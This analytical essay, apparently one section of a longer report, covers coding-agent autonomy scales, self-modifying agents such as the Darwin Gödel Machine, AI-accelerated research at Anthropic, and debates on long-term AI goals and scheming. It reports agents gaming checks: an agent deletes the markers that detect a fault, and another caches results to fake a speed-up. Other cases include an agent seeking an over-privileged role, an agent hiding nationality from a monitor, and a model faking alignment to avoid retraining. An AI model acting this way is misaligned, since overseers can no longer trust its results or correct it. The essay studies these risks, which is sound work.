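Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and the agent reads 18 files, makes eight edits and runs four commands. Under Claude Code's original default, the user has to approve the 12 edits and commands. With automatic approval, the same model can make the same edits and run the same commands without the user approving any of them.

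On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the first arrangement, in which the agent waits for permission before each edit, is closest to L2. Waiting for permission makes the agent resemble L1, but it plans its own steps, which an L1 agent leaves to the user. The user can also edit the files directly or take over at any time. Although the user approves actions, the arrangement is not L4, because an L4 agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential.

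With automatic approval, the agent moves to L3 if it still consults the user about which approach to take, and to L4 if it returns only when it can't continue. It doesn't reach L5, because the user can still interrupt and redirect it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is harder to apply, because their definition of autonomy as a "capacity" and their descriptions of the levels suggest different answers. The table gives both answers, using their grades for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools as a stand-in for the model's own.

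| Scale | Approval of every edit and command | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | L2 | L3 or L4 |
| OECD | Low: acts only if a person approves | Medium: acts unless a person stops it |
| Autonomy as a capacity (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | A.3 | A.3 |
| Autonomy as an arrangement (same scale) | A.2 | A.3 or A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.3 | E.3, perhaps too low |
| Goal complexity | GC.4 | GC.4 |
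| Generality | G.3 | G.3 |

The model is the same in both columns. It can handle the same goals and range of tasks, and it has the same METR time horizon. Only the rows that describe the arrangement with the user differ.

How to rate a coding agent's efficacy is less clear. When a person approves each command, the environment is largely mediated. Without approval, the agent may directly delete files on a live server. This is neither mediated nor physical, and the scale has no category for it.

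### Ability or permission

How to read the table depends on the dispute over whether autonomy is an ability or a permission. If it is an ability, the agent has the same autonomy in both columns and a developer can measure it before release, but if it is a permission, the agent's autonomy rises as soon as the user changes a setting.

Feng and colleagues better explain why one model behaves so differently in different products. But their definition leaves the agent's autonomy to the developer, while the usage data show that users decide much of it. Their proposed test also measures what the agent can do without help, rather than how much autonomy it is given. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and the testers then add human help step by step until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. A better model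 would need less help and get a higher level, even if its developer hadn't changed how often it must consult the user.

An agent's ability also matters because users can easily widen its permissions. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A developer who assesses a model's risks therefore can't assume that users will keep the restrictions. Similarly, Feng and colleagues consider an agent that can earn its own revenue once a user clicks "approve" about as risky as one that needs no approval.

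It is better to report what an agent can complete without help separately from what it may do without asking. A company needs the first to choose a model and both to decide how to supervise it.

Autonomy also depends on who chooses the goal and the means. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts to make money. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the ratings were 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. These ratings hardly changed when the AI chose the goal as well.

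In these stories, responsibility shifted toward whoever chose how to do the task. A coding agent makes most of those choices even when a person approves each command. But the stories included no approval step, so they don't show whether carelessly clicking "approve" would have moved the blame back to the user.

### The scope of what an agent may do

None of these levels measures how much harm an agent could do. An agent can delete a database in a second, or read files for an hour without consequences. Anthropic had Claude score almost a million API tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and the two scores often differed. Automated checks of whether a system was running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been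 simulated, but they are good evidence against using autonomy as a measure of risk.

Feng and colleagues deal with this by separating autonomy from "agency", which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator could run all day unsupervised, with high autonomy but little agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use efficacy for a similar purpose. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues instead include impact in their measure of autonomy, along with oversight, and score both by inspecting the code that runs the agent. Inspecting the code is cheaper and safer than running the agent. But as Feng and colleagues reply, code doesn't show how users and agents interact, and the usage data suggest that this interaction matters a lot.

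Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, proposes that risk and reversibility should limit how much autonomy an agent gets on a task. He asks how quickly people would notice a mistake, how cleanly they could undo it, and what would prove the work correct. By this test, an agent may deserve more autonomy when rewriting a payment system that has strong tests and is easy to roll back than when writing documentation that nobody can check. His suggested measures include the longest unattended run whose work somebody accepted.

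Limits on an agent's scope can also stop actions that a user approves by mistake. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control over the company's cloud account, but an automated check blocked it. A tired user might well have approved the command, but it would still have failed if the agent's account had lacked the right to grant that role.

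## Agents that change their own code and instructions

A coding agent with write access to the files that make up its harness can change how it will work the next time it starts. It might give itself a better editing tool or rewrite its standing instructions, while the model's weights stay the same. Researchers have built several agents designed to change themselves in this way.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

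Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent. It had a tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Their system then repeated the following steps 80 times and produced one new agent each time:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents. A high test score makes an agent more likely to be the parent, and so does having few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
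2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test runs and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent add that feature to its own code, which creates a new agent, the child.
4. Test the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

The archive keeps new agents even if they score no better than their parents, because a feature that doesn't help now may become useful once another feature exists. On one benchmark, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Zhang and colleagues tried the loop without an archive, always continuing from the latest working version. It did worse because one bad edit made every later improvement harder.

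On SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The Polyglot gain looked larger during the run, from 14% to 38%, but that was on a sample of 50 tasks. We should expect a small sample to overstate the gain when a system tries dozens of variants and picks the top scorer on that sample, because the top score is partly luck. The SWE-bench figure also comes from a sample, though a larger one.

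The improvements were ordinary engineering, such as viewing selected lines of a file and replacing a single passage without rewriting the rest. The agent also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. These changes also helped when the agent ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

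The agents could change their tools and way of working, but not the weights of the models they used, the benchmark tasks that defined success, or the outer loop that picks parents and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining the model and editing the outer loop to future work. They also report that one SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees.

### Harnesses that an outside system rewrites

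*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that do long tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Its system, RiseHarness, uses tasks that an agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails under identical conditions. It compares a successful run with a failed one, using a log of the harness's internal operations in each. If the same problem recurs across tasks, RiseHarness searches the code of other harnesses for solutions, writes a change and reruns the tasks. It adopts the change if the overall pass rate goes up. The model's weights, the tasks, the grading and the rules for accepting a change stay fixed.

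The two models in the study ended up with different harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got checks that require evidence before the agent may declare a task finished. GPT-6-sol got better recovery of interrupted sessions and clearer reports of which files had changed. The table shows the results on the 100 tasks used to guide the changes, with four attempts at each.

| Measure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-6-sol |
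|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 56.75% → 64.00% | 50.25% → 55.50% |
| Tasks solved in all four attempts | 37 → 51 | 39 → 46 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 71 → 73 | 59 → 60 |

The new harness mostly made DeepSeek's model more reliable at tasks it could already solve. The number of tasks it solved on every attempt rose by 14, while the number it solved at least once rose by only two.

On a second benchmark that hadn't guided the changes, GPT-6-sol's pass rate rose by 3.09 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 7.3 points for DeepSeek's model, but that figure comes from the version that scored best on that same benchmark. The fairer figure is also 3.09 points, from the version they had selected on the original tasks. Each model did worse with the harness that had evolved for the other.

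Another experiment found a sharper limit, with a rewritten harness giving no clear gain on kinds of task unrelated to those used to develop it. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite LongCat-2.0's harness over four rounds, using three tasks that involved making computer systems faster. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new harness raised LongCat-2.0's average score by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind. It raised GPT-5.5's score on such tasks by 0.03.

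This is a little surprising, because the new rules seem general. They told the agent to work out what the grader rewards, to try a larger change when the score stops rising, and to restore its best version before finishing. Li and colleagues suggest that three tasks of one kind capture little of what other kinds reward. Evaluations of a self-evolving agent should therefore use tasks unlike those it evolved on, since its score on the original tasks will overstate its gains.

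### What counts as self-evolution

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* classifies these systems by what changes, when, how and where. An agent can change its model, its memory and prompts, its tools or its overall design, either during a task or between tasks. Methods include rewards, imitation of good examples and selection from a population. "Where" refers to whether the agent evolves for general use or for one field. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves for programming, changing its tools and workflow between tasks by selection from a population.

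The scheme is good for comparing systems, but it doesn't specify who has to make the change for it to count as *self*-evolution. A harness that a human engineer improves between tasks could be classified under "what", "when" and "where" in the same way as one that an agent improves.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* addresses a different confusion. It separates three layers that researchers often run together under "self-evolve":

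- A multi-model harness assigns roles to different models, for example planning to one and coding to another.
- A learnable harness has rules that some process can improve, such as when to check a result.
- Co-evolution updates the model, the harness and the improvement process together, using experience from deployment.

A multi-model harness doesn't evolve if its assignments never change. RiseHarness clearly belongs to the second layer. The survey discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine under co-evolution, as a step towards systems whose improvement process can itself change. But the machine's weights and outer loop are fixed, so it fits better under learnable harnesses.

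If self-evolution means lasting change that a system makes to itself, then whether a change qualifies depends on whether it outlives the task and whether the system chose it. The table applies these two criteria to particular cases.

| Change | Who chooses it | Self-evolution? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps notes for one job and then deletes them | The agent | No, because nothing lasts |
| An agent writes down lessons and reads them in later tasks | The agent | Yes |
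| A user adds a rule to the agent's saved instructions | The user | No |
| An agent adds a rule to its own instructions | The agent | Yes |
| A Darwin Gödel Machine agent edits its own code | The agent, though a fixed program decides whether to keep the result | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 rewrites LongCat's harness | Another model | Not for LongCat's agent, but yes for the two models as one system |
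| A company retrains a model on records of its past work | The company | No |
| An agent retrains its own model and switches to the new weights | The agent | Yes |

Opus and LongCat show that whether a system counts as self-evolving can depend on where we draw its boundary. In RiseHarness, too, the model that proposes a change may differ from the one that has to work with it. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine used two models in its Polyglot run, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the edits and o3-mini attempting the benchmark tasks. A report of self-evolution should therefore name both the model that makes the changes and the one that uses them.

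The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a software problem. It changes itself in a lasting way only if it keeps those tools for the next problem, so we can't classify it without knowing whether it does. If an agent writes a change to its own code and an engineer has to accept it, the agent has still changed itself, but with less autonomy.

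Self-evolution also does not always improve an agent. Li and colleagues had seven models write down lessons from one finished task and then attempt others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093, and the number of its runs scoring zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none, apparently because its lessons stressed checking and undoing bad changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell by 0.017. On one task, Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds storing results for reuse, a technique it had learned elsewhere, although the inputs rarely repeated.

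### When each improvement makes the next one easier

Recursive self-improvement is a narrower idea, in which each gain also increases the ability to make further gains. An agent that remembers every customer's address gets better at making deliveries, but no better at improving itself. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could also surpass them at designing machines, and that the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

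Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 is a theoretical design for an agent that changes its own code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the machine rewrites its code once a built-in search has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility, the quantity it is designed to maximise. The proof search is part of the code, so the machine can improve that as well. In practice, however, such proofs are infeasible. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool for running tests, which might help one agent and confuse another, depending on the model's training. Their Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests changes by experiment instead, and "Darwin" refers to this process of trial and selection. This gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, because passing a benchmark shows only that a change helped on that benchmark.

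The machine's self-improvement is partly recursive. Editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so a better coding agent should also be better at improving itself. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. It improved early, but its gains quickly tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the evolved agents had become better editors, though the underlying model never changed and still limited what they could do.

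The agent with the best coding score also may not have the best descendants. A later design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants rather than its own score. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

Even real recursive self-improvement need not lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first improvement takes ten days, and each one cuts the time needed for the next by 10%. Ten improvements then take 65 days, and even an endless series would take only 100 days. But easy improvements tend to come first. If each one also takes 15% more work to find than the last, progress slows even though the system keeps getting better at improving itself. Each step takes 3.5% longer than the one before (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035), so the tenth takes almost 14 days.

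### How AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic

AI can also speed up AI research without any system modifying itself. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned one of two Claude models and had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Neither model changed during the experiment, but faster training could help researchers build the next model, which might help them more.

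METR looked for this effect across a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The news site Bot Mutiny gives the main figures in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

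METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, without AI's contribution the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the explanation.

None of this required Claude to modify itself. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life". People at the company use one model to write code, run experiments and analyse data, and the company then trains another model, so improvements in one model help people improve the next.

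The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos was released, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain.

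The 80% is harder to assess. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers can check part of the case for faster progress, but they largely have to trust METR on how much of the speedup AI has caused.

If the estimate is about right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If better algorithms and more computing power each supply half of normal progress, then for total progress to double while computing power grows at its old rate, progress in algorithms has to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

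Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of the work. Her range of two to three times the output therefore requires four to nine times the work. Good ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, so she puts the speed-up needed today at about ten times. Informal estimates by Anthropic's staff are close, at about twelve times.

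The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If the model gave work an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the output would take less than five times as much work. With an exponent of 0.3, it would take about 39 times as much. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain.

The remaining bottleneck may be judgement, such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Further progress of this kind would let AI take over more of the loop. METR already thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

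A regulation covering only agents that rewrite themselves would apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which spent two weeks improving the tools around an unchanged model, but not to the acceleration at Anthropic.

### Self-modification on short tasks, and long tasks without it

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed itself through fairly short tasks. Every run had a strict time limit, and most Polyglot exercises involve writing a single file. No agent had to follow a plan across the 80 rounds, because the outer loop and the archive carried progress from one round to the next.

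A system can change itself many times without containing any agent that is good at long tasks. The search as a whole produces a long chain of descendants, since each edit builds on earlier ones. But a simple program with fixed rules runs the search, and each agent only has to complete one edit and some tests.

Li and colleagues' main experiment shows the reverse. The agents improved the programs they were given, but their own code and weights stayed the same. Seven models attempted 36 research tasks in a fixed harness, each task with a limit of 2 to 12 hours, and every run started afresh. A long time limit didn't guarantee a long chain of steps. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average score of 0.739, and submitted about 12 tested versions of its work per run. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.652 and submitted only two or three.

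The agents did learn within a task. Li and colleagues stopped runs about halfway and erased the agent's history and notes, but kept its current solution. For six of the seven models, the next version was worse on average than when the agent kept its memory. The loss was 0.145 for LongCat-2.0 and 0.036 for Opus 4.7. This memory helped with a long task without changing the agent for the next one, much like the checkpoints that level H2 requires.

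### Whether safety properties survive

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents from their coding runs. They ran every agent in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, and recorded every edit so that a reviewer could trace a fault to the generation that introduced it. But an agent's score depended only on its coding ability, so the loop did not favour agents that kept a safety check over agents that dropped it. Zhang and colleagues warn that such gaps in a benchmark could amplify misalignment over the generations.

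Suppose each edit has a 1% chance of disabling a check that no test covers. After 30 edits in one line of descent, the check has a 74% chance of still working (0.99³⁰). If disabling it also raises the score, perhaps because the check was slow, selection will eliminate the working check much sooner.

Agents can also learn to defeat the test for a safety property. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their machine to reduce a common fault in which a model's output reports a tool run that never happened. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the fault, although it had been instructed not to.

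Saved memories can spread the same kind of fault. After one of Li and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down a shortcut that it called "semantic mocking". It then had to speed up SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a piece of data. It computed the answer during the warm-up, stored it and returned it when the timing began, so its best score rose by 0.62 although the function was no faster. A note in a text file had carried the shortcut from one task to another, while the model's weights, and therefore any safety training, were unchanged. The rule in LongCat's evolved harness about working out what the grader rewards has a similar weakness, since it is good advice only if the grader rewards the right thing.

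An overall score can also rise while performance on some tasks gets worse. RiseHarness adopts a change whenever the total pass rate rises, even if some tasks that used to pass now fail. It examines runs of tasks the agent reliably passes beforehand to make such failures less likely. A developer who cares about a particular safety property would have to test for it separately in every generation and reject any version that fails, even if that version is better at coding.

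The other option is to put the property where the agent can't edit it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a part of the system that no agent can modify and that can halt the rest. Their sandbox and outer loop already provide some of this protection. Systems such as Hyperagents, which can rewrite their own improvement procedure, give up part of it, and an agent that retrained its own model could also lose the safety training in the weights.

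## Whether success at long tasks implies lasting goals

An agent that spends three weeks moving a company's files to a new database has to deal with failed tests, crashed servers and its own mistakes, and return to the job each time. It behaves as if it wants the migration finished. If it also has goals of its own that outlast the job, it could have a reason to resist people who try to stop or change it, so whether it has such goals matters for safety and for any regulation of agents with long-term goals.

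### Soares's argument

In November 2023, Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that the two properties are nearly the same fact. He was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and who asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. His argument has four steps:

1. Long tasks take place in a large world that the AI sees only in part, so it will meet obstacles that no plan foresaw.
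2. An AI that drifted towards a new target at each obstacle would rarely reach its first one. To succeed reliably, it has to get round the obstacle and steer back.
3. An AI that brings about the same outcome from many starting points, despite many obstacles, "wants" that outcome in the behaviourist sense.
4. An AI that becomes good at long tasks will therefore want things more, in this sense.

A "behaviourist" definition of wanting concerns only what a system does. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree, and thinks it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to succeed at long tasks without wanting things to a greater degree.

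He also claims, while admitting that he argues for this even less, that the AI's target need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. If an AI similarly ends up with the wrong target and is very good at removing obstacles, anyone who tries to shut it down would be another obstacle for it to remove.

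The first four steps are hard to dispute, mainly because the third is a definition, and Soares calls the point almost tautological. The conclusion about shutdown also requires assuming that skill at overcoming obstacles inside a task extends to people who interfere from outside it. Soares uses a chess program as an example of mild wanting, since it steers towards checkmate however its opponent plays. It overcomes a huge range of obstacles, but they are all chess moves, and a commenter replied that the program does nothing if the opponent flips the board over.

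A coding agent might likewise recover from any crash and still stop when its user says so. The chess example is only partly reassuring, though, because the chess program cannot notice or prevent a flipped board, whereas a coding agent may be able to read about its own off-switch and edit the script that controls it.

A later review of the post points out that an agent can also want several things at once. It might want both to finish the migration and to act with integrity, and it could put integrity first whenever the two conflict.

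### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a system can be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. His test is to ask the same system about Y. If it helps just as well, it has a general skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and the person asking the question chooses the goal. For example, a route planner that finds the way to Leeds doesn't want to go there, since it finds the way to York just as readily.

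Christiano thinks Soares's argument switches between two meanings of "want". Language models already suggest ways around obstacles when asked, so by Soares's definition they already want things. Arguments about AI risk depend on a stronger kind of wanting, one that people can't control with a new prompt or detect with a test. He still expects more capable AI to be more likely to want things, especially reward or something that usually comes with it. He attributes this to getting high reward in a wide variety of situations, and doubts that long tasks have much to do with it.

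Soares had argued elsewhere that a question-and-answer system can't do long tasks by handing over a finished plan. Suppose a project involves 20 experiments, each with two possible results, and the best next experiment always depends on the results so far. A complete plan would have to cover over a million sequences of results (2²⁰), while a scientist who does the experiments one at a time has to interpret only 20 results. To be useful, a reasoner therefore has to run throughout the project, and Soares thinks that reasoner is what people have to align.

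Another commenter answered that we can ask again after each result. Asking 20 times removes the problem of the million sequences and doesn't require the system to care about the end of the project. The commenter compared such a system to a short-sighted employee who keeps getting new instructions from a manager with long-term plans. A critic objected that employees do want to please their bosses. That is true, but wanting to please the boss today is a short-term goal.

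The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar case in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically. You can't work out how, but you can recognise a good next step when you see one. An AI that cares only about your immediate rating of each suggestion does best by suggesting good steps, and following them may earn you the billion dollars.

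This works only if you can judge the steps and the AI can't take control of the ratings. If you judge the steps poorly, you are likely to get plans that merely look good, rather than plans for the AI to seize power. Carlsmith accepts that some tasks may be too hard for people to check, that developers may not be able to give an AI short-term goals even if they try, and that a powerful short-term system may be easy to turn into a long-term one. He still thinks a short-term system would be quite a bit safer than an AI with the year-long goal.

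### A forecast, and the trouble with testing it

One commenter asked Soares for predictions and predicted that AI would do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without having general goals that hold across situations. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, the commenter gave an 85% chance that an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. The chance of both is therefore about 60% (0.7 × 0.85).

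The participants did not agree on a test for "tool-like". One critic thought science was many insights away from having one, while the forecaster suggested asking a group of researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. Neither outcome for the novels would therefore necessarily have settled the dispute.

A novel is also a poor test of Soares's argument. As Christiano noted, a writer can decide on the ending, write it down and then add hints of it to earlier chapters. Few outside events disrupt that plan, even if the book is long. Running a shop for a year would be a better test, because suppliers fail and customers change their minds.

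### What the model and harness want together

The forecaster expected most agency to come from the harness, which prompts the model to plan, criticise, act and repeat. Another commenter, trying to state the opposing view fairly, pointed out that this may not help much, because a model with no goals of its own can be part of a larger system that behaves as if it has goals. For example, a trading program may work relentlessly towards a profit even though the calculator inside it is only a tool.

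In the commenter's version of the argument, the danger can grow without any change in the model. Developers want systems that handle more obstacles, so they give the harness more freedom to act, then do so again for harder problems. At some point the system as a whole might be dangerous, although nobody ever trained a network to have goals about the outside world. (The commenter thought that strong forces would prevent this.)

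Christiano's test gives the same result for the combined system as for the model, as long as changing the prompt changes the target. But where the goal is stored affects what people can do about it. A person can read and replace a goal that is in the instructions and the files that hold the plan, but deleting those files won't remove a goal that training has put in the weights.

Several participants agreed on this point more than they seemed to. One thought that visible, controllable wants would be fairly safe but would still be wants, and that Soares had claimed no more than that. Another conceded that the reassurance would fail if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning rather than human-designed prompts. Developers now commonly use such training to make agents better at long tasks, so the reassurance is weaker than it was in 2023.

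### Task length, persistence and goal horizon

Much of the disagreement comes from treating task length, persistence and goal horizon as one property. Persistence is how hard the agent keeps trying when something goes wrong during the task. A system's goal horizon is longer when its own goals concern outcomes further in the future.

| Case | Task length | Persistence | Goal horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
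| An agent moves 400 files, repairs every failure and stops when the tests pass | Long | High | The end of the migration |
| An agent gives up on the same migration at the first failed test | Long | Low | The end of the migration, at most |
| An agent can't change one setting without permission and tries 40 ways round the block | Short | Too high | The end of the task |
| A chatbot won't help build a bomb set to explode in ten years, because it cares about the victims | One reply | None needed | At least ten years |
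| A model gives the answer its trainers like, so that they won't alter a goal it hopes to pursue later | One reply | None needed | Beyond its training |

The bomb case adapts an example from Carlsmith. Developers often use short conversations to train models to be harmless, but they also want the models to avoid harm that comes much later. People therefore sometimes want a model to have a distant goal horizon.

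Soares's second step is about persistence, and some evidence suggests that the skills involved matter. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) treats persistence, dexterity and adaptability as separate abilities that support long tasks, and tests them with simple generated exercises. One adaptability exercise correlated with scores on SWE-bench, the set of real software faults, at r = 0.95. These results are preliminary, and better models tend to do better at everything, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability caused the success. The correlation also doesn't measure whether any goal lasted beyond the exercise.

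In October 2026 OpenAI suggested that some misbehaviour by its agents might be "benign" over-persistence. "Benign" can only describe the motive, because an agent with no aim beyond its task can still do serious damage by trying 40 ways around a block. Tighter permissions and clearer rules for when to stop should help with over-persistence. They would help much less against an agent with a lasting goal, which could wait for a task with looser permissions.

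### Goals within and beyond a training episode

How far ahead a model's goals reach may depend on how long after an action its training still rewards the results. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period after an action within which training directly pushes the model to care about the consequences, rather than as one attempt at a task. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the episode can't be longer than six months, because later events couldn't have affected the training. It may well be much shorter.

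A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the episode ends. If developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, it might learn the goal of getting coins within ten minutes, or of getting as many as possible over all time. Both goals could earn the same reward, in which case the reward would not favor either. Which one the model learns could then depend on something else, such as which is simpler for the network to represent. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who try to influence the world trillions of years from now.

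The difference affects what a misaligned model has reason to do. A model that wants only a high reward in the current episode may cheat on its task, but it gains nothing by preparing for later episodes. A model with a beyond-episode goal may behave well during training to protect that goal. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a robot that wants to go to B but whose trainers reward it for going to A. The robot goes to A until they can no longer alter it, then goes to B. Carlsmith uses the term "schemers" for models that seek reward in training as a way to get power later.

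Developers can't assume that the unit they call an episode is an episode in this sense. For example, suppose an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training rewards only the present day's points, the agent should take the point. Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple agents trained by one standard method did take it. With Q-learning, another method that was supposed to optimize only for the present day, some agents gave the points to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time.

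Choosing between whole agents can also extend the period. If developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favour agents that sacrifice early games to prepare for the last one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores a coding agent by how well its descendants perform, could similarly favour agents whose actions help later generations but lower their own scores.

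Task length therefore has a limited role. If an agent receives its only reward when a three-week migration succeeds, training pushes it to care about consequences up to three weeks away. Carlsmith thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, whether episodes are long or short. This claim about probability is much weaker than Soares's claim that success without wanting would be close to a contradiction.

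### Training that rewards only the next step

Google DeepMind has tested a way to get plans that pay off later without rewarding an agent for what happens later. The method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe in *MONA* is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum of present and future rewards, while MONA maximises only

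r₀ + a₀

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and a₀ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent is myopic, like one with a discount factor of 0, so any foresight it learns from its rewards has to come from the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one step to set up undeserved reward at a later one. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings, using the same rewards for MONA and for ordinary training.

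In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA agent's, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Training gave the MONA agent no incentive to write easy tests, because reward from the second step did not affect how it learned the first.

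In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using it.

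A mistake in one experiment complicates the loan result. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more by mentioning nationality, but it still hid nationality. The hidden code probably came more from the model's existing reluctance to mention nationality than from the monitor's pressure.

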